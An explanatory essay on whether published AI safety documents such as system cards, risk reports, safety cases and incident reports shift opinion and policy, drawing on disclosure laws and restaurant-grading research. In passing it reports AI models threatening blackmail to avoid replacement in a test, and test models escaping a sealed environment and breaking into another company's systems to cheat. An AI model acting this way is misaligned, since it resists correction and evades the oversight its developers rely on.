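# Whether publishing AI safety documentation shifts public opinion and policy

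## The documents and the argument for publishing them

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish documents about the dangers of their own products. These documents describe how the companies test a new model, which dangerous abilities they found, what safeguards they added and sometimes what went wrong. Since 2025, several governments have required companies to publish some of this information. Companies publish for various reasons, but one hope is that if the public and lawmakers knew what the companies know, they would demand better safeguards, and rules would follow.

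Nobody has settled whether publishing AI safety documentation shifts public opinion and policy. Direct evidence about AI is thin and mostly dates from 2025 and 2026. The record is much longer in other fields, where governments have for decades required factories to publish their pollution figures and restaurants to post their hygiene grades.

### Four kinds of document

Safety documentation means the papers an AI developer publishes about the risks of its systems. The most familiar kind is the system card, which a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests, abilities and faults. Shorter versions are called model cards. Company staff write system cards for customers, outside researchers and reporters. Anthropic's May 2025 card for its model Claude Opus 4 is more than a hundred pages long. A passage that became famous describes a test in which testers placed the model in a fictional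 company and let it read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

A risk report gathers the evidence for and against danger at a company but does not try to prove safety. In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot risk report on sabotage, the danger that one of its models would act on aims of its own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not completely negligible.

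A safety case has a stricter form. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue its way out. To show how that might go, Buhl and colleagues sketched a case for an imaginary model open to anyone with a free account:

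- The objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
- The argument is that the model lacks the ability to do such harm even if it tries, because it stays below a set of capability "red lines".
- The evidence consists of test results, reports by outside testers who attacked the model, and consultations with experts on where the red lines belong.
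- The scope includes a safety margin for about a year of expected improvement. Once the model has used up the margin, the developer has to write a new case.

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers came closer to a working example, but only for one danger, that of a model covertly scheming against its developer. They tested current models for the skills this would require and showed how poor performance could support a case that a model is unable to do serious harm by scheming.

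Safety cases are written for reviewers and decision-makers, and publishing them is optional. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Safety cases have a long history in nuclear power and aviation, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well such cases work. Whether AI companies should be writing safety cases or risk reports is also disputed.

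The last type of document is the incident report, in which a company tells the public or an authority about something that went wrong with an AI system. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI published a preliminary report on a break-in by its own models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models were taking an internal test of hacking ability when they found an unknown flaw in a server and used it to reach the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. They then used further flaws and login credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that would help them cheat on the test. One of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Nine days after OpenAI's report, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Anthropic disclosed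 that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during security tests because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet.

In all these cases, the company that writes the document also has the most to lose from its contents. The company chooses most of the tests and all of the wording.

### What companies must publish, and what they may keep from the public

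Three American states have passed disclosure laws for AI developers: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place heavier duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

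The European Union has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the code as one way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it, and Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Soares (2026) noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026.

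| Law or code | Status in December 2026 | Public | Authority only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Critical incidents, within 15 days; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | As in California | Critical incidents, within 72 hours; summaries of risk from internal use |
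| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | As in California, plus a redacted report of a yearly outside audit | Critical incidents, within 72 hours; summaries of risk from internal use |
| EU code of practice | Commission can enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to reduce risk | Full framework and model report; serious incidents |

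The safety framework in the table is a company's standing plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks. The transparency report covers one model and summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can include it in a system card, so these laws largely make an existing practice mandatory. Illinois went furthest, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit.

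The column on the right matters most for any theory that depends on changing public opinion. The events most likely to alarm people are recorded in files that the public cannot see. In California, companies submit incident reports through a confidential portal, which the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. State law exempts the reports from public records requests. Cal OES will produce a yearly overview from 2027, but it will be anonymised, so the public will not learn from it which models were involved, as CalMatters (2025) pointed out. New York's overviews start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The public may also learn little about models that a company uses only in-house, because the duty to publish a transparency report begins when the developer makes a model available to others. A prototype like the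 one in the Hugging Face break-in might never have a report.

That break-in also exposed a gap in SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which covers death or bodily injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the OpenAI case fell outside the law, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called this a mistake.

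The European arrangement is even more confidential. Companies that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office their complete, unredacted safety framework, while the public gets high-level summaries and sometimes not even those, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Act separately requires companies to publish a summary of their training data. Even so, the authorities were not well informed in July. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them on model safety. The Commission has not named the companies that received those, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory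 Powers*.

Federal law could still displace the state rules. A House draft of June 2026 would require published safety plans and audits every six months, and would freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws. Democrats won both chambers in November. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described the direction of federal AI policy as still unclear.

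### The argument, taken apart

SB 53 opens with a list of findings in which the California Legislature gave its reasons. Companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough; legislation was needed to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks"; and transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust. The political hope behind publication is more specific than that, and it needs five things to be true:

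1. People outside the company learn the contents of a document.
2. What they learn changes what they think.
3. Some of them act on it.
4. Lawmakers respond, either to the public or to the document itself.
5. The documents stay informative once they have consequences.

Hardly anyone will read a hundred-page system card, so the premise about learning applies mainly to the journalists, researchers, campaigners and officials who turn a document into something others can use. Much depends on what they pick out. News of the blackmail test spread because it makes a good story, while a table of test scores for biological weapons knowledge may matter more but get less attention.

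People who expect publication to change public opinion disagree about the direction. California's legislators expected better information to improve public trust in AI, while a campaigner for stricter rules expects the same information to cause alarm. Both effects could occur, in different readers or with different documents, but only alarm would create demand for safeguards in the way the argument for publishing expects. Changing someone's position also differs from changing how much the issue matters to them, which political scientists call its salience. A voter who already favours regulation might start to base their vote on it.

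Many worried people will do nothing, because acting takes time and one person's letter rarely decides anything. Lawmakers can hold hearings and introduce bills without ever adopting a rule, so discussion of published findings in a legislature is weaker evidence of policy change than it may look.

Each of the first three premises depends on the one before, so losses multiply. As an invented example, if 1% of a country's 100 million adults hear of a finding, a tenth of those change their minds, and one in twenty of the people who changed their minds act on it, then 5,000 people act, or 0.005% of adults. That would not show up in any national poll. But 5,000 letters might well move a committee that normally gets none, so a small number at one step does not defeat the argument, though a zero would.

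Unlike the other premises, the premise that documents will stay informative concerns what happens if the rest of the argument works. A company that has been harmed by one frank passage has a reason to write the next one vaguely, or not to run the test at all. The state laws discourage this by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation in California. But they also exempt statements made in good faith, allow redactions for trade secrets and security, and let each company write the framework it reports against. Since a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has some incentive to promise little. The Illinois audits may help, but the auditors will check compliance with these same duties.

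### Three routes from a document to a change

Some routes to safer conduct don't need all five premises, but the public route does. On that route, people learn, change their minds and act, and lawmakers respond to them.

In the direct route, a document influences officials without first changing public opinion, so only a few well-placed people need to read it and care. Something like this happened on 4 September 2026, when Wiener and the two state lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws responded to the Hugging Face break-in. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes their open letter, in which they called the models' behaviour a "warning shot" and urged the leading companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification. The three said that this request was no replacement for government action.

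On the anticipation route, the discloser (the company that publishes information about itself) changes its conduct because it expects scrutiny. A team that knows it will have to describe its safeguards in a system card may improve them first, even if no outsider ever reads the card. This route is the hardest to observe because, when it works, the company fixes embarrassing problems before it publishes. Diario TI reports that after July OpenAI tightened containment, widened its monitoring and paused part of its work on advanced models. This is not a clear example of anticipation, because the company had every reason to repair a hole in its own test environment whether or not it published anything.

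Distinguishing these routes prevents some bad inferences. A poll showing that nobody has heard of system cards would be strong evidence against the public route but would say little about the other two. Because California's incident reports are confidential, they can work only through officials or through a company's dislike of having to file them.

### What would count as evidence

Claiming that a publication caused a change means comparing the actual world with one in which the company never published. Nobody can observe that second world, and research methods differ in what they use as a substitute for it.

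In a randomised experiment, researchers might give a randomly chosen half of a sample a summary of a system card and the other half an unrelated text, then ask everyone the same questions. Apart from chance differences, which researchers can estimate statistically, the groups differ only in what they read, so a gap in their answers is an effect of the reading. Such experiments provide strong evidence on whether information changes minds. They can't show whether anyone would have come across the summary in ordinary life, and they often can't show whether the effect lasts more than a week.

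In a natural experiment, circumstances divide people in a way that has little to do with the outcome, and researchers compare what happened on either side. A common calculation takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the other:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose that support for AI rules rises by nine points in towns whose local paper covered a system card and by six points in similar towns whose paper did not. The estimated effect of the coverage is then three points, provided that support would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both sets of towns. This method is close to useless for measuring how the state laws affect public opinion, because a document on a company's website is as easy to read in Ohio as in California, so there is no unaffected group. The laws start in different years, which would normally allow a comparison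 between states, but that doesn't help when everyone can read the same documents. Comparing companies above and below the revenue threshold is little better, because only a handful of firms train models of this size.

In a repeated poll, researchers ask new samples of people the same question over months or years. The results can show that opinion moved and roughly when, but anything else in the news during that time could have caused the change. In a case history, researchers trace a single decision through drafts, hearings and interviews to see who read and cited what. This can reveal a mechanism that no poll would catch, but case histories are prone to selection bias because people write them about laws that passed and seldom about reports that nobody answered.

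Confounding occurs when another factor causes both the publication and a change in opinion or policy, or coincides with the publication, and makes the two appear linked. The EU's power to fine AI model providers began on 2 August 2026, twelve days after OpenAI's incident report, but the date had been set more than a year earlier. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, before either company's disclosure, so the disclosures cannot have caused it. If he had signed it three weeks later, six days after OpenAI's report, many people would have linked the two.

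Even when a report is published before opinion or policy changes, its effect is hard to separate from that of the event it describes. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it, so there would have been some public account without OpenAI's. The three lawmakers' letter in September was a reaction to the break-in, and it is unclear how much OpenAI's decision to publish added to that reaction.

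States also copy one another's laws. CalMatters reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, credited California's act as the basis for her own state's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built on the same template. The three laws are therefore probably little more than one response to published risks, and that response drew on an expert report that California's governor had ordered.

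In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing for this kind of break-in. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* treats this as a reversal because, it says, the company opposed the bill in 2024. But SB 53 belongs to the legislative session that began in 2025, and Diario TI found that OpenAI's August 2025 letter to the governor, which asked for state rules to line up with federal and international ones, never named the bill. By that account, the incident changed the company's position less than the headline suggests.

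## Usable information: when disclosure works in other fields

American governments required companies to publish facts about themselves long before AI developers began publishing system cards. Some of those policies changed how companies behaved, and the public ignored others. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, is the best-known account of why the results differed.

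Under a policy of targeted transparency, a government requires companies or other organisations to publish specific facts in order to reach a stated goal, such as fewer injuries. The facts must be updated regularly and published in a standard form so that people can compare them. This differs from right-to-know laws such as the US Freedom of Information Act, which open government files in general so that citizens can hold officials to account. It also differs from ordinary regulation, such as a pollution limit, because organisations need only disclose the facts and can otherwise carry on as before. The policy relies on other people's reactions to make change worthwhile. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) note in *Targeting Transparency* that governments tend to use it when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

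The state AI laws only partly fit this definition. They have a stated goal and require publication, but they set no standard format that would let readers easily compare companies' reports.

### The action cycle

Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe how disclosure is supposed to work as a cycle of six steps. Their favourite example is Los Angeles County, which has made restaurants display hygiene grades since 1998:

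1. A government sets up the policy. The county orders restaurants to post a grade.
2. New information reaches the public. A card with an A, B or C appears in the window.
3. Users notice the information and weigh it. A couple looking for dinner sees a C.
4. Users act. The couple eats next door.
5. The discloser notices and weighs what users did. The owner sees takings fall and works out why.
6. The discloser responds. The owner cleans the kitchen.

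The cycle can break at any step, and even a complete cycle may not achieve the policy's goal. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish a policy's effects, which are changes in what users and disclosers do, from its effectiveness, which is whether those changes advance the goal. Congress required nutrition labels in 1990 to reduce heart disease and cancer. If shoppers use the labels to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed what people buy without advancing that goal.

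In this theory, the cycle depends on the information becoming part of decisions that people already make. Users have little time and rely on habits and rules of thumb, so they will use new information only if it helps them get something they want, they understand it, and it reaches them at the time and place of the decision in a format they can take in. Restaurant grades do well on all three counts. School report cards do worse on timing, because parents choosing a house won't find them in the estate agent's office.

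Managers at the disclosing organization likewise respond only if users' reactions affect something they care about, such as profit or reputation, and only if they can detect those reactions and act on them. A carmaker may see sales of a rollover-prone model drop and still need three or four years to redesign it. Managers sometimes act before users react. Food companies introduced healthier product lines well before nutrition labels became compulsory.

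### What the eighteen cases showed

Fung, Graham and Weil tested the theory on fifteen American policies and three international ones, from company accounts to the labelling of genetically modified food. In the chapter *What Makes Transparency Work?* they examined eight of the American policies more closely, because other researchers had already measured the results. Some policies were highly effective, some moderately effective and some ineffective.

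Company accounts were among the successes, though few ordinary savers read them. Brokers, analysts and fund managers do, and a company sees their reaction in its share price almost at once. Even this system failed badly in 2001, when the energy trader Enron collapsed after hiding losses from its investors. Mortgage disclosure worked through officials. Since 1975, American banks have had to publish figures on whom they lend to. After early figures suggested discrimination, Congress let regulators consider a bank's lending record when deciding whether to approve its merger.

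Labels on hazardous chemicals at work had little impact, partly because workers who read them had few other jobs to go to and little power to change the workplace. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 left people unsure what to do when the colour changed. State schemes for disclosing medical errors had three problems: deciding whether a death was an error can take a long investigation, few people are present when an error happens, and patients choose hospitals on their doctor's advice or have no choice. At least the first two problems also apply to errors inside an AI company.

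In other cases, people used the information in ways lawmakers had not intended. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of laws that disclose where convicted sex offenders live. Lawmakers wanted neighbours to be watchful, but some neighbours attacked the offenders.

The cases also suggested that disclosure policies are more likely to decay than to improve, as companies find loopholes and markets change. The policies that got stronger had organised groups representing users, benefits for at least some disclosers, and content that people could understand. The three researchers chose mature policies that others had already evaluated, and they acknowledge that this was not a random sample, so we can infer little about a new policy's odds from the share of successes among the eighteen.

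### Grades in restaurant windows

Much of the theory's reputation depends on evidence from Los Angeles restaurants, where disclosure seemed to have made people healthier. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie presented this evidence in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003).

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted for grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them on 16 January 1998. Restaurants scoring 90 to 100 got an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C, while those below 70 got a card showing only their score. Cities within the county could decide whether to require restaurants to display the cards, and most did by the end of 1998.

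Jin and Leslie found that the average restaurant inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and 1998, but much of that came from changes in how inspectors counted points. After allowing for those changes, they attributed 4.4 points to compulsory grade cards. They then used confidential sales tax records to see whether customers cared. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. For an average restaurant, the gain from an A came to nearly $15,000 a year.

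Higher hygiene scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens. After Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation to keep a restaurant from getting a B. So they examined hospital admissions, which inspectors can't adjust. In 1998, admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Their full analysis, covering 1995 to 1999, estimated that compulsory grading reduced these admissions by 20%.

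No one published a re-examination of this figure for more than fifteen years. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) began theirs, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, while planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. They found that food-related hospital admissions fluctuate so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect, and wondered why it had been so visible in Los Angeles. They collected hospital data for 1983 to 2009, reports of foodborne illness for 1990 to 2015, and salmonella reports going back to 1964.

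The longer record included an obvious rival explanation, one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which hit the south of the state and peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data began. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers brought in testing and vaccination, and cases fell across Southern California for years afterwards. In 1998 reported salmonella rates fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Much of the comparison group was in Northern California, which had largely escaped the outbreak and so had no such decline.

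There was also a fault in the statistical model. Jin and Leslie had two comparisons available, other places and other digestive illnesses, and the natural way to combine them is to apply the before-and-after subtraction twice:

effect = (change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles − same change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − same change elsewhere)

Their model left out a term, which forced foodborne and other digestive admissions outside Los Angeles to follow one shared trend, although foodborne admissions were falling and other digestive admissions were rising. The error is clearest when the comparison area is the rest of Southern California. On the study's logarithmic scale, foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 in both places, and other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere, so the two areas barely differed. The faulty model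 replaces both figures for the comparison area with their average, a fall of 0.05. Los Angeles then appears to have had an extra fall in foodborne admissions and an extra rise in other digestive admissions, which together produce a spurious effect of −0.28.

The table gives the estimated effect of compulsory grading on food-related admissions in 1995–1999, converted from logarithms to percentages. The second row gives 1999 figures from a placebo test, in which the researchers treated the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades when Los Angeles did.

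| Comparison | Original model | With the missing term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles against the rest of California | −27% | −18% |
| Rest of Southern California, where no county changed its grading, against the remainder of the state | −27% | −19% |
| Los Angeles against the rest of Southern California | −27% | 0% |
| Los Angeles against the rest of California, counting campylobacter | −26% | −10%, not statistically significant |

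Ho and colleagues' hospital data were grouped slightly differently, so the original model gives 27% here instead of 20%. Jin and Leslie had left out Campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning. The placebo row is the most damaging because places that did nothing show the same "effect" as Los Angeles, with or without the correction.

In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that foodborne illness in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, thought this unlikely. Southern California's ten counties cover more than 55,000 square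 miles, and a spillover should spread gradually from Los Angeles, but the apparent effect appeared in every county at the same size in the first quarter of 1998. A spillover would also undermine the original study, which used neighbouring areas for comparison. Both sides agreed, among other things, that results with the missing term are more trustworthy and that the television exposé and the political pressure after it make the effect of the grade cards hard to isolate.

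The critics have the stronger argument, but they did not show that grades have no effect on health. In an earlier version of the paper, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the improved designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. The 0% estimate in the table has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a true fall of up to about 18% is compatible with the data.

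Ho and colleagues did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. In Fung, Graham and Weil's terms, the grades had effects, since customers changed where they spent their money, but nobody has shown that the grades were effective. This weakens the theory, which had treated Los Angeles as its model case. Its claim about embedding holds up better, because customers did respond to simple information at the restaurant door. Similarly, in a New York survey cited in a brief by CityHealth, which promotes restaurant grading, 81% of adults had seen a grade in a window, and 88% of those said they had considered it when choosing where to eat.

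Even so, the health finding continued to feature in political debate. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after 2003, and Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates they could identify. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded, still reports falls of 13% to 20% on its website.

### The case against mandated disclosure

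Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, think the whole approach is a mistake. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, reviewed studies of loan terms, medical consent forms, contract small print and much else, and concluded that compulsory disclosure regularly fails and that the failure is built in. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, put it more bluntly: disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, a review of their book, lays out the premises:

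- People avoid decisions. In one study half of patients wanted the doctor to choose their treatment, and in another employees typically spent less than an hour planning their retirement investments.
- People don't read what they receive. A typical American mortgage closing involves 49 separate disclosure documents, and even Richard Posner, a famous federal judge, admitted to signing his home loan papers unread.
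- Many of those who do read can't use the information, because they lack the literacy, the numeracy or any familiarity with the subject.
- Disclosures compete with one another. Each new one takes attention from the rest, and nobody could keep up with them all.
- Simplifying doesn't help, because the decisions themselves are complicated. The annual percentage rate sums up the cost of a loan in one number, but it can't tell a borrower whether to prefer low total interest or low monthly payments. Lawmakers also keep adding items to any form that starts out short.

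Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure succeeds only if lawmakers demand the right facts, companies supply them honestly and clearly, and readers find, understand and apply them. They think this requires so many steps that it almost never works. In their 2015 essay *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, they urge policymakers to work out which problems need meaningful regulation and then what kind would help.

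The premises about reading and attention are hard to dispute, and they fully apply to a hundred-page system card, but the conclusion is too sweeping. Bubb argues that the critique works against disclosures meant to support careful deliberation but misses those that work through a quick impression. A C grade in a restaurant window is an example of the second kind. Bubb would test which disclosures work instead of presuming against disclosure. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* similarly argues that the two professors ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to succeed.

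*Digitizing Disclosure* describes one such test, run in San Francisco with the city and the review site Yelp. When Yelp began showing hygiene scores, purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst offenders reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received an alert became less likely to receive another. The facts came from the city throughout, but the presenter and the format changed.

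Intermediaries like Yelp answer much of the critique, because people can make decisions without reading the documents themselves. Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard set of facts that a lawmaker wants an individual to have before choosing, not publication in general, so their critique is not about a journalist who spends two days on a system card. But intermediaries have their own interests, and Fung and colleagues warn that a campaign group may exaggerate a danger to attract members.

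Ratings work best when people broadly agree on what to measure and trust whoever does the measuring. Los Angeles inspectors took off five points for food kept at the wrong temperature, and few cooks would dispute the principle. People agree much less about which test results show that an AI model is dangerous, and the developer runs most of the tests. Even for restaurants, *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious flaws in grading, including grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

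### Who would use a system card?

We can use the action cycle to predict what a long system card can do by asking who uses the card, what decision it could inform, and what else that user could choose.

A member of the public who pays for a chatbot decides each month whether to keep paying, and several companies sell similar products. The system card is still of little use to her because it is too long, uses terms she doesn't know, and isn't on the page where she enters her payment details. A one-page summary with a rating could fix all of that, but the deeper problem would remain, because switching doesn't protect her. A diner who avoids a restaurant with a C hygiene grade avoids that kitchen's food poisoning, but a customer who leaves a developer with weak safeguards against biological weapons is just as exposed to an attack as before. She might act as a voter instead, but elections are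 years apart and system cards don't mention candidates. The theory predicts that she will ignore the card because reading it isn't worth her time.

A corporate buyer is much closer to the restaurant customer. Suppose a bank is choosing a model to handle customer records. It has a shortlist, a signing date and staff whose job is to read technical documents, and the card is published with the model, when the bank needs it. If the card reports how often the model obeys malicious instructions hidden in an email, that rate bears directly on the bank's own losses. The developer will notice a lost contract and may well ask why. Disclosure could then change both what buyers choose and what developers do, provided that rival developers report tests similar enough to compare.

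But the bank wants to protect itself, while the state laws are about catastrophic risk. A developer could win the contract by fixing data leaks and do nothing about weapons. As with the dieters and the nutrition labels, disclosure would change behaviour but make little progress towards the goal. A buyer might care about catastrophic risk if it feared being sued or shamed for using the model, but something other than the card would have to create that fear.

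A regulator's goal is much closer to the law's, and its staff can read a hundred pages and ask for more. The card's usefulness to them depends on what they are allowed to decide. The public card adds little for the EU's AI Office, which already gets fuller reports from companies that sign the code. In California, officials can use a published report to check whether the company kept to its own framework. Mortgage disclosure had more effect once regulators could weigh the figures in merger decisions that banks cared about. The nearest equivalent for AI would be the power to hold back a model's release. The draft that senators were negotiating in September would give the federal government that power.

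## Public knowledge: who learns what the documents say

Customers, corporate buyers and regulators can use a system card only if they know about it and can understand it. A document is available if anyone who looks for it can get it. Awareness means knowing about the document or at least something in it, and understanding means having beliefs that roughly match what the tests showed. Anyone with an internet connection can open a system card, but hardly anyone may know it exists, and a finding can become widely known in a distorted form. The state disclosure laws deal almost entirely with availability.

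### Cards that nobody had to write

The largest study of the availability of documentation, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), predates those laws. It examined Hugging Face, a website where developers upload AI models for others to download. On 1 October 2022, the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads, so people who downloaded a model could usually have read something about it first.

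People who read a model's card would often have found little about its faults. Liang and colleagues used software to search the cards for keywords and found that 74.3% had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on test results. Among the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on test results. Even in this group, most limitations sections included a disclaimer, for example that the model was not intended for production use. Cards were also short, averaging 191 words, and the share with a limitations section was falling.

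Liang and colleagues then tested whether a card changes what people do. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the next week. They compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the upload with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. They measured each model against its own earlier average so that the most popular ones would not dominate the results.

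In the second batch, downloads of models with new cards rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for models without, an effect of −0.2 percentage points. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving, on 24 November that year, fell within three weeks of both uploads.

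The experiment leaves open whether model cards raise downloads, and it provides even less evidence about whether anyone read the warnings. A detailed card often includes instructions for running the model, which could make the model more popular even if nobody reads the limitations. If disclosure is meant to make people more careful, a 29% rise in use is not clearly a success.

Later work found similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, the measures used to test it and the computing power it needs. About 60% covered unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how people can understand the model's workings. The sample is small and the scoring method differs from Liang and colleagues', so the figures can't show whether cards improved between the two studies. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025)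 looked at published system cards and found no mention of security or safety incidents that the developer had fixed in the current release. Most of the cards were PDFs or web pages without the fixed structure that software needs to compare them.

### Length and language

The leading developers' system cards are long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 has a table of contents that runs to page 124. At 250 words a page and 240 words a minute, the document would take more than two hours to read. There seem to be no public figures on how many people open or finish a system card, although companies could easily count visits to their own websites.

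A member of the public who opened this document would need to know some technical terms. A "rollout" is a single run of a test. A "snapshot" is a version of the model saved during training, which may behave quite differently from the finished product. "ASL-3" is the third of Anthropic's levels of safeguards. The passage on the blackmail test, one of the easier ones, is on page 28, in subsection 4.1.1.2.

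There is little research on how well ordinary people understand such documents. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reviews some of it. In one study, researchers redesigned a standard table of a model's right and wrong answers, explaining its terms in context and adding arrows to show the reading order. Non-experts understood the new version significantly better. In another, Bracamonte and colleagues gave non-experts a short or long version of a model card, and the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI. Presentation evidently matters, but neither experiment involved a long document about catastrophic risk.

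A more recent approach is to write separate versions for different readers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that presents the same test records in a detailed view for researchers and a plain one for regulators and other non-technical readers. In the plain view, a missing technical field becomes the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People who work with test results mostly liked the tool, and one called the time it saved "huge". Their response suggests that the tool is convenient, but nobody tested whether it helped them understand the results better. It also suggests that even professionals find the ordinary documents slow to read.

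### How much people know about the companies

In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, nearly eight in ten Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Americans know less about the companies that write the documents.

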